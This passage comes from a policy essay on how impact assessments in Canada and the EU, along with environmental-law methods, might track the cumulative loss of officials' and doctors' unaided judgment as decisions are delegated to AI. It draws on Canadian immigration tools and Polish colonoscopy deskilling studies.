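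About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the Directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses taxes and pays several benefits, is exempt because its own statute excludes it. The Directive also doesn't cover the provinces, which run most welfare and health services. Departments may leave out any system developed or bought before April 2020, unless they have since changed it significantly. A count of delegations based on the published assessments would therefore omit the oldest systems and some of the largest programmes.

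Within the departments it covers, the Directive applies to simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and to any system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's file. It still applies if the officer makes the final decision, so it covers decisions signed off by a person, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. The system must assist or replace "human judgment, discretion or critical thought", so a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 is not covered.

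Departments do not have to assess systems used for research, brainstorming or drafting documents, because these tasks do not directly affect anyone's legal rights. But officials can lose skill by handing over either a decision or the analysis behind it.

### How the answers produce an impact level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Data questions account for 55 of the risk points and impact questions for 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Most of the impact questions concern the system's effects on people's rights, health, privacy and economic interests, and how long any harm would last. Departments must also estimate the system's effect on the sustainability of an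 ecosystem.

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score; otherwise, mitigation doesn't change the score. For example, a system with a risk score of 96, or 57%, is in Level III. If the department earns 62 points for mitigation, the risk score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II.

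This small change can determine whether a person must be involved. The table combines the current score ranges with requirements from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 revision.

| Level | Risk score | Who may decide | Expert review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system, with staff able to override it | None | Assistant deputy minister |
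| II | 26–50% | The system, with staff able to override it | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The earlier text already set different requirements for human involvement at Levels II and III, so in the example, good answers about consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy would remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. None of those answers would show whether the staff could still judge a case on their own.

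Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This makes the form easier to complete, but it counts an unknown risk as a low one. Under the Dutch nitrogen rules, by contrast, a project cannot go ahead while reasonable scientific doubt remains. Nobody has measured how quickly most kinds of official lose a skill, so a question about it would often get the lowest score under the Canadian rule.

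The training requirements have a similar gap. Staff learn to use the system and explain how it works, with recurring courses at the higher levels, but the Directive doesn't require them to practise making the decision without it. The 2023 text did require departments with Level III and IV systems to plan for times when the system was unavailable. A department could have met this requirement by keeping enough staff in practice or by arranging a backup server. The 2024 draft left it out.

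The draft added a duty to record each time a person overrides the system. These records could help an assessor track whether staff still exercise judgment, though a fall in overrides could mean either that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. An assessor could find out which by giving staff some cases without the system's answer and comparing the results.

The assessment has more legal force than an environmental impact statement under NEPA, because a higher impact level brings specific duties. But even a system with the highest possible score, 100%, could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it and the department met the other requirements.

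The questionnaire also has no question about how much practice the staff have left, so the first and sixteenth systems in the caseworker example could get the same score.

### A published assessment of work-permit decisions

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has published more of these assessments than any other department. One of them, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), covers two tools for work permit applications from people already in Canada. One tool handles permits for recent graduates and the other handles most extensions. Both use rules that staff wrote, with no machine learning.

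The tools sort applications by complexity. They can approve an applicant's eligibility if the application is routine, but they can't find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, considering matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. Officers handle the more complex applications from start to finish.

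IRCC is fairly open in the assessment about the judgment that officers hand over. It answered yes to the question of whether the system would make assessments requiring judgment or discretion, which added 4 points. Using data from several sources and connecting to other computer systems added 4 points each. The total of 52 points put the tools in Level II. At that level, IRCC could have let the tools decide without an officer, so it keeps more human involvement than the Directive requires.

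Another question on the form was whether the project would have major effects on the number or roles of staff. IRCC answered no, which scored 0 points. That may well have been true of these two tools, since officers still see every application. But IRCC also wrote that automation would free officers to concentrate on other cases, so their work would change at least a little. The impact answers don't record how many eligibility decisions officers made before, how many they would still make, or how many an officer needs to make to stay competent.

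IRCC could reply that officers will get more practice in judgment, because the cases left to them are harder. This is a reasonable argument for experienced officers, but the assessment doesn't distinguish them from beginners, who need routine cases to learn on.

IRCC continually checks whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as its tools. It designed this check to detect bias, and the check is also the most useful safeguard for tracking officers' skill. If officers decide the sampled cases without seeing the tool's answer, the check gives them some practice and produces a record of their judgment. But IRCC uses the officers as the standard for testing the tools. If officers gradually lose their skill, or learn to decide as the tools do, agreement could stay high while the check became less informative.

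The form did require IRCC to consider the environment. IRCC recorded little to no impact on the sustainability of an ecosystem, which added 1 point to the score, more than the answer about staff added.

### Other tools in the same department

The impact answers for the work-permit tools don't mention the other eligibility tools that IRCC was using. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes many of them. The table adds the two work-permit tools and counts only tools that can approve some applicants' eligibility.

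| Date | Type of application | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, extended in January 2022 | Visitor visas from abroad | 3 |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners already in Canada | 1 |
| October 2022 | Visitors in Canada asking to stay longer | 1 |
| 2023 (assessment published) | Work permits for people in Canada | 2 |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners overseas | 2 |

That makes at least nine tools. The list is probably incomplete, because IRCC also has a tool for International Experience Canada work permits, and in November 2025 the Government of Canada added an assessment of another tool, for study-permit extensions, to its online portal. The briefing note covers key projects and omits the two work-permit tools, so it isn't a full register either.

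Earlier, IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in parliament, had listed seven published assessments with an impact level for each. Adding those levels would be meaningless, because two Level II systems do not make a Level IV system. The score mixes data security, legal rights and technical design, so it has no common unit like the mols of nitrogen that the Dutch can add up. Counts of the eligibility decisions that each tool takes from officers would be much easier to combine.

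It still wouldn't show who had lost the practice. Nine tools could each affect a different team, or they could all reduce the experience of officers who move between teams. IRCC's briefing note doesn't give the number of officers, their workloads or how often they change teams.

IRCC has consistently denied that the tools replace people. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) states that reports of the technology replacing officers are incorrect, and the 2026 note states that staff reductions are not linked to AI tools. Even if both statements are accurate, they are about jobs and do not show how much practice the remaining officers get.

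In early 2026 IRCC also gave its staff an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis. The department does not allow generative AI to support decisions on client applications, so the chatbot probably falls outside the Directive. Someone assessing the effects on officers' skill would want to include it, because officers might use it for much of the work around those decisions.

### The two European assessments

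EU law has two assessments that cover some of the same systems. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and address the risks. It may assess several similar operations together, but Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, found no duty to consider cumulative effects with other operations. The organisation also doesn't have to publish the assessment, whereas in Canada an outsider can at least collect the published assessments and compare them.

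Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before first using most kinds of high-risk AI system. Banks and insurers must do so for certain uses, such as credit scoring. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it may harm them, how people will oversee it and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong.

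Article 27 comes closer to addressing the loss of human judgment, because it requires an organisation to describe its human oversight. The Act also requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority. But a hospital could meet these requirements for one system by naming a doctor who is competent today. It would not have to assess whether its other systems were depriving younger doctors of the practice they need to take over from her.

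The organisation must send its results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Public authorities generally must also put a summary in an EU database, although entries about policing and migration go into a non-public section. The database could become a partial register of delegations, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to add up their effects.

These assessments were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's member states adopted amendments on 29 June that changed the dates for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review. The first is for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that decide benefit claims, and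 the second is for AI built into regulated products. Article 27 concerns the first group, so it should apply from 2 December 2027.

### Criticism of these assessments, and the replies

Selbst became more cautious about the idea he had helped to introduce. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argued that regulators depend on a system's developers for information, which gives the developers a good deal of control over the result. A company may turn the assessment into a routine compliance exercise that protects it from blame. Selbst still thought the assessments worth having, because regulators could learn from the records how companies build these systems and what rules might work, even if the assessments changed few designs.

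The Canadian evidence supports both points. IRCC was judging its own project's effect on its own staff, so it had an obvious interest in a favourable result. But without its published answers, nobody outside the department would know that it considers eligibility a matter of judgment, or that it compares officers' decisions with those of the tools.

Metcalf and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argued that an "impact" is something an assessor has decided to record, and that it may differ greatly from the harm people experience. They wanted the people affected to help define the impacts. Here those people would include officers as well as applicants, since an experienced officer may notice that new colleagues can't explain a decision long before a wrong decision harms an applicant.

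Kaminski objects more broadly that the new AI laws mostly regulate risk, an approach that assumes society will use the technology and only needs to adjust it. Regulators then have trouble with harms that are hard to quantify, she argues, and seldom ask whether an agency should use the system at all. She lists the erosion of human expertise among the common concerns about AI, alongside bias and lack of transparency. Developers can test a particular system for bias and try to correct it, but no adjustment to the work-permit tools would restore practice that officers had lost to the visa tools.

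The Canadian form includes a question about alternatives to automation. IRCC answered that it had considered them and found that automation would bring greater gains in speed, which was probably correct for that programme. The same answer could be correct for every other programme, so the question doesn't help a department decide how many programmes to automate.

Defenders can reply that these are reasons to improve the assessments. Kaminski herself recommends keeping risk regulation but combining it with stricter precautions and legal liability, and cites Alessandro Mantelero's *Beyond Data* (2022) for the view that such regulation can protect human rights. An early review also lets officials change a design before they have paid for it, while a court case after the harm comes too late for that.

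Canada's rules leave some room for improvement. The Directive's stated aims include reducing risks to Canadian society as well as to clients. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system's surroundings change quickly. IRCC could treat the arrival of another eligibility tool as such a change and update its earlier assessments. It could also report how many decisions of each kind its officers still make without a tool. No single tool's team could produce that figure, because it would need records from all the others.

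## Proposals for assessing the combined effects of digital systems

Two legal scholars at KU Leuven in Belgium have proposed using environmental law to bring such records together. Nathalie Smuha looks for public institutions that could protect interests no individual is likely to defend, such as equality and the rule of law. Athena Christofi adapts cumulative assessment to cities that keep adding new technology, with privacy as her main example. Neither set out to track the loss of human judgment, so their methods would need some changes for that purpose.

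### Harm to individuals, groups and society

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) uses the example of a biased facial recognition system to distinguish three kinds of harm. A Black man whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone the system treats this way, even if they have never met. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system never scans.

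Smuha's example about public officials comes closest to the loss of human judgment. An official who has to approve an AI system's decision may not know enough to tell whether it is justified. She thinks it helps little that the system only advises, because an official with a large backlog may see a thorough check as a mere delay. The official then can't really answer for the decision's legality, and this weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with the office.

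In all of Smuha's examples of societal harm, an individual is also harmed. Human judgment, however, can be lost even when every decision is correct. That loss still fits her definition of societal harm as more than the sum of harms to individuals.

She gives three reasons why individual remedies miss this kind of harm. People may not know that it has happened, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). People may also have consented in return for something they wanted, without considering the effect on others (the egocentrism problem).

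All three apply to the benefits office. A claimant can't see whether the official who signed her letter could have decided the case unaided. Her case is one of the 500 that a caseworker used to decide each year, so automating it removes only 0.2% of that caseworker's annual practice. She may also be glad to get an answer the same day.

### Smuha's three borrowed mechanisms

Smuha would require a public body to assess a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. The body would publish the assessment and let anyone comment. Once the system was running, the body would evaluate it regularly and give independent auditors the information they needed. Canada already requires public bodies to do an assessment in advance and publish it, but an assessment of this kind covers only one system at a time.

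A monitoring agency could assess many systems together. The model is the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information about the environment and works with a network of 38 countries. Smuha proposes that a new or existing agency do the same for AI's short- and long-term effects on society. Such an agency could start with the officials' skill and then look for everything that affects it, as a cumulative assessment should.

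Smuha's remaining proposal is a set of procedural rights that don't depend on proof of personal harm. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. People may also comment on certain decisions, and go to court if an authority breaks these rules or other environmental law. With similar rights over AI, a retired caseworker could ask an office how many of its staff still decide claims themselves, though this would be of little use if the office had never collected that information. Smuha notes that several jurisdictions, including the EU, have not fully implemented the right to go to court.

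She also has doubts about measurement, because damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill or air pollution, and an agency can't monitor something without a way to measure it. She suggests dividing an abstract interest into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. This helps, but an index might fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Human judgment is in one respect easier to measure than the rule of law, because an assessor can give officials old cases with known answers and count how many they get right.

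In 2021 Smuha criticised the European Commission's draft of the AI Act for treating each high-risk system in isolation and leaving out the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use. The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 of the final Act also covers one system at a time.

### How proportionate projects could add up

Christofi treats a city's technology projects as the pressures and its residents' fundamental rights as the valued components. European human rights law lets a government restrict many rights for a legitimate purpose if the restriction is proportionate, meaning it strikes a fair balance between the right and the purpose. Officials normally judge proportionality separately for each project.

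In Christofi's example, a city installs smart cameras at busy junctions to count passers-by and detect unusual events. It keeps the data only briefly and secures it well, so the project is proportionate. The city then puts sensors in its parks to learn how people exercise, and on buses and at stops to measure crowding. Finally, it fits street lights with noise meters, which dim the lights or display a message when people are loud at night. Christofi took the park sensors and the street lights from real projects in Leuven. Each project has a sensible purpose and could pass the same proportionality test as the cameras.

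Together, the projects may leave residents with few places where nobody is recording them. Anyone who combined the data could identify people more easily and work out their daily routines. Residents who felt watched might avoid some places or change how they behave, and this would also affect their freedom to meet and speak. Christofi argues that the total restriction could become disproportionate even though each project was proportionate on its own.

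This argument has a gap because the benefits of the projects also add up. If each project does more good than harm, together they should too, unless the harms grow faster than the benefits. Christofi's best reason to expect faster growth in harms is that combined datasets reveal more than separate ones. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. She cites research in Amsterdam in which residents described a feeling of "hypervisibility", but acknowledges that nobody knows whether they avoid public places because of it.

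The caseworker example has the same structure, and the reason the harm would accelerate is clearer. Losing practice does little damage until caseworkers get less than the minimum they need. A real assessment would have to show that such a minimum exists.

Christofi doesn't expect courts to examine these combined effects in advance. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled on a police trial of facial recognition in South Wales and declined to consider hypothetical future uses. She therefore turns to impact assessments, although she accepts that they cost money, cause delay and are often superficial.

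### Amsterdam's 321 initiatives and its sensor register

A city can't assess the combined effect of its projects until it knows what they are. Christofi cites a 2022 study by Voorwinden that identified 321 smart city initiatives in Amsterdam. The municipality had no central strategy for them, though an organisation called Amsterdam Smart City loosely coordinated them. In cities generally, transport companies, electricity networks and research groups may all start their own projects.

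Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021) was a step towards an inventory. Under this ordinance, anyone who places a sensor in a street, on a vehicle or boat, or in a building open to the public must notify the city at least five days beforehand and state what data the sensor will collect. They must also report when they remove the sensor or change what data it collects. The city keeps a register of these notices. The ordinance came into force on 1 December 2021, and owners of existing sensors had six months to comply.

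The ordinance exempts private individuals' sensors and those the authorities use to keep public order or investigate crime. A privacy assessment based on the register would therefore omit some of the most intrusive devices. The city said it wanted people to be able to find out who was collecting data and complain if necessary. The ordinance doesn't require anyone to study the sensors' combined effect. *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens*, a Dutch legal study, concludes that the ordinance offers only a limited improvement in the protection of fundamental rights.

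A sensor register would be even less complete as a list of decisions delegated to software. A program that decides benefit claims needs no sensor in a public place, so it could take over thousands of decisions without appearing in the register. Christofi considers the findings of earlier impact assessments more valuable than a list of projects and urges cities to publish their data protection assessments. For tracking the loss of human judgment, the most useful addition would be the number of decisions each system has taken over from people.

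### Why Christofi prefers a city-wide assessment

EU environmental law already requires cumulative analysis at two levels. Under one directive, a developer must describe how a large project's effects combine with those of existing and approved projects. Under a 2001 directive, a public authority must carry out a strategic assessment of certain plans and programmes before adopting them. The authority describes the current state of the environment, predicts cumulative and other effects, and compares reasonable alternatives. It must consult the public and other authorities, consider their comments, and monitor the results.

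Christofi thinks strategic assessment suits cities better, partly because earlier policy has often settled whether a city needs a project by the time someone proposes it. A public authority can also draw on other authorities' data and expertise, which a private developer may struggle to obtain. When there isn't enough data for precise predictions, a strategic assessment can use scenarios instead.

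Scenarios would have helped the state with the 1,000 caseworkers, which didn't know how many AI systems its programmes would buy. An assessor could have calculated the effect of ten, fifteen and twenty systems, and the state would then have known roughly how many to allow.

Under Christofi's proposal, the municipality would lead the assessment and could make it compulsory through its own rules. It would map existing projects, set objectives for protecting rights, then assess the combined effects and decide how to reduce them. During the process, it would consult data protection authorities, equality bodies and residents. Christofi mentions researchers in Brussels who walked with groups of residents past cameras and sensors in several Belgian cities and asked for their views on the devices.

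A strategic assessment needs a strategy, and Amsterdam had no central one for its 321 initiatives. Similarly, the US Supreme Court refused to order a regional study in *Kleppe* because no one had proposed a regional plan. Christofi points out that several cities are adopting smart city strategies, and she wants the assessment to be part of preparing them. In cities without a strategy, someone would first have to persuade the city to write one, and then persuade the agencies and companies that run their own projects to follow it.

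### Germany's attempt to add up surveillance

The German government has tried to measure a combined effect like the one in Christofi's example. Its constitutional court has repeatedly ruled that the state's surveillance powers must not subject society to near-total surveillance. According to the heise online news report *Monitoring*, the justice and interior ministries commissioned the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to find a way to calculate how much surveillance there already was. The ministries published the results in 2025.

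The researchers found 3,228 powers and variations of powers in federal and state law. They rated each one on nine criteria of intensity, such as how secret it was and whether it affected people other than the target. They also considered safeguards, such as independent oversight, and used formulas to give each power a value.

The researchers then needed to know how often the authorities used each power. The intelligence services gave them no figures, citing secrecy. Many police forces didn't record the information in a structured way, and their case systems often had no standard field for the legal power behind a measure. The researchers therefore could not say how close Germany was to total surveillance.

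The available figures show why a list of powers is not enough. In 2022 airlines sent the Federal Criminal Police Office more than 424 million pieces of passenger data, so this one measure could matter more than hundreds of rarely used ones. Similarly, a government might have only a few AI systems and still have handed over most of its decisions to them.

An authority that wanted to track human judgment could avoid part of this problem by adding fields to its case records for whether an official decided the case and whether that official saw an AI system's answer first. Since 2021, the German state of Saarland has required its police to enter the legal basis when they apply for a measure, which suggests that such records are practical. But an authority needs to start them early, because it may not be able to reconstruct this information for old decisions.

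### Adapting the method to human judgment

Most of Christofi's steps would still work, but an assessor would have to change what goes into them.

| Step | Christofi's city assessment | Assessment of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the valued component | Residents' enjoyment of a right | Ability to make and check one class of decisions without AI |
| Set the boundary | The city | Everyone who shares the skill, wherever they work |
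| List the pressures | Technology projects and their impact assessments | AI systems, job cuts and changes in training |
| Describe the baseline | Current enjoyment of rights in the city | Past test results and caseloads, where records exist |
| Consult people | Residents and rights bodies | Experienced staff, trainees and people the decisions affect |
| Judge the total | Whether the restriction is proportionate | Whether enough competent people remain for the tasks society wants them to do |

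The assessment's boundary is particularly important because a doctor may train in one city and work in another. A city could keep all its experienced doctors while the country stopped training new ones, so a ministry or professional body would often be a better choice than a municipality to lead the assessment.

The legal test also has to change. Christofi's test of whether a restriction on privacy is proportionate relies on residents' legal right to privacy. Residents don't normally have a right to an official who can decide without AI, so the assessor would need another threshold, such as the number of people required to check a sample of decisions and take over during a failure. Smuha's procedural rights could let the public challenge that number once someone has set it.

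Two papers suggest that an assessor would find few existing methods and little data. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI policy should protect the whole planet as well as people, cites systematic reviews that found no methods for anticipating AI's indirect, cumulative and long-term effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that well-being research on AI focuses on social cohesion, inequality and employment, and hardly addresses effects on how people think.

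### Proposals from 2026

Some recent work recognises the cumulative problem without offering a way to assess it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, describes how each handover of human judgment can "look reasonable and remain well controlled" while people gradually lose power. The framework excludes this loss of power from its scope because no single failure causes it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for continuously monitoring AI's effects on society instead of relying only on one-time certification.

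Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a more measurable approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They point out that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They model decisions in terms of "decisive coalitions", groups able to settle an outcome if their members agree. Their metrics cover how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to them.

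Suppose a five-member board decides by majority, so any of the ten possible groups of three members can settle a question. If AI systems replace two members, only one of those groups consists entirely of people, and three contain just one person. The smallest decisive group still has three members, so a measure of its size alone would miss the change. If an AI system replaces a third member, the three systems can outvote the two remaining people.

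Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and monitoring these coalitions over time. But the coalition metrics measure who has power, and someone can keep a vote after losing the skill to use it well. In a Canadian system at Level III, a person must make the final decision, so the metrics could show full human control even if that person always accepted the system's advice. The model does allow for AI systems that influence people by choosing which options they see. Moon and Boudreaux's most useful recommendation for tracking human judgment is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which would require it to keep the necessary expertise.

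In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) makes the proposal closest to environmental health science. He compares "low-risk" AI systems to lead and other contaminants that regulators once accepted in small amounts. An assessor would record how often and how long people used such systems, how strongly the systems shaped their thinking, how many different ones they used, and how old they were. The effects might add up, amplify one another, or stay negligible until exposure reached a critical level. The caseworker example follows the threshold pattern if the state keeps all its staff, and the additive pattern if it cuts jobs.

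Šucha considers the evidence strongest for dependence in decision-making, citing studies that link GPS use to poorer spatial memory and automation to a weaker sense of control. More speculatively, he hypothesizes that delegating many everyday decisions reduces people's confidence in their judgment generally. He says this hypothesis would be weaker if heavy delegation in one area left people's decisions in other areas unaffected. That result would not rule out the loss of human judgment, because officials could still lose the particular skill they had delegated.

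He would have developers consider the other AI systems their users already rely on and estimate whether one more would push people past a critical level, but an individual developer is unlikely to have that information. His plan for public monitoring is more practical. It starts with a three-year pilot to measure people with different levels of exposure, and he accepts that the case for intensive regulation would weaken if the pilot found no significant link. He also admits that the comparison with pollution is imperfect, since people use AI consciously and can respond to it.

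To assess decision-making, Šucha proposes experimental tasks and questions about reliance on algorithms, which existing programmes such as the European Social Survey could include. A general population survey could detect a broad change but would probably miss a loss of skill within one profession. In a state with ten million adults and 1,000 caseworkers, a random survey of 2,000 adults would include an average of 0.2 caseworkers. An assessor would have to test caseworkers directly to find out whether they were losing their skill.

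## Colonoscopy in Poland: a cumulative assessment tried on one skill

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, are one of the few professions whose unaided skill hospitals already measure. They pass a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and remove any they find. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

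Some hospitals now use AI that draws a box around anything in the camera image that looks like a growth. The doctor still decides what to remove but delegates part of the search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors who regularly used such a system searched on days without it.

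### What the Polish study found

Four Polish centres introduced the same AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a clinical trial. From then on, the system was active only on some days, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues later used the records to compare unaided examinations from roughly three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

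The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of falls reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain.

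The fall also varied between centres. The paper gives each centre's rate before AI use began and its total for both periods, which is enough to work out the later rate.

| Centre | Unaided detection rate before AI | Unaided detection rate after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centres 1 and 3 started with the highest rates and had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few, with or without AI. The five female doctors' combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. With so few doctors, a handful of them may account for much of the result.

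Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). They therefore seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could fail to detect a real change.

### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors were much busier in the second period. The centres did 795 qualifying examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that doctors may have paid less attention to each examination as a result. The best test would be how long they spent inspecting each bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues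 had no data on this.

The second group of patients was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the detection rate by six points, though, the share of patients under 60 would have had to rise by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year drop in the median doesn't suggest so large a shift. The second group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. After adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. They could not adjust for everything, however, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

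The results from the days with AI are harder to explain. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found without AI in the same months but less than the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of these systems may overstate the benefit, because the doctors in the unaided group have already lost some of their skill. But detection was lower than before even with AI, so something else may have affected every examination in the second period, such as haste or a different mix of patients. Deskilling could also lower the aided rate, since the software can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view. A comparison group of hospitals without AI during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

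Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. Later, in reply to letters about the paper, they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is genuine. In an interview quoted in Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, co-author Romańczyk said the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently, and hadn't tested whether the decline was reversible.

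In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but described it as "skill reallocation". If the software reliably spots growths, a doctor may put less effort into spotting them and more into making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. On this view, the change is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. That may be right, but the study measured only what the doctors found, so it can't show whether they became better at anything else.

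### Results from other countries

Researchers had not clearly reproduced the Polish result by late 2026. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study provided direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI.

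*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The indicator was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

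This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided skill was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors work alone again. Their results also don't rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five points, and the indicator ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show if doctors were missing more of them.

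A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors kept working both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, the unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But doctors can get better through ordinary experience in three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

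AI may affect doctors in training differently from experienced ones. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The software may have taught the first group what to look for, but with three doctors in each group, differences in talent or supervision could also explain the gap.

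### A trial assessment of Poland's endoscopy service

These studies provide enough material to attempt a cumulative assessment of the whole Polish endoscopy service, following the eleven steps in the US handbook roughly in order. The valued component would be Polish endoscopists' ability to find adenomas without AI.

Doctors disagree about whether this ability needs protecting. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart without a stethoscope, for example. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, thinks AI is different because its performance can change, sometimes for the worse, as the world around it changes. People therefore have to keep supervising it, and a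 doctor who can't find adenomas without the software may struggle to notice when it starts to miss them.

The indicator would be the unaided detection rate, and the baseline would be 28.4%, the rate before AI. An assessor who started collecting data only in early 2022 would have taken 22.4% as the normal unaided rate, and AI would have appeared to add about three percentage points. Aided detection was in fact about three points below the original rate. As more hospitals adopt AI, doctors whose rates can serve as a baseline will also become harder to find.

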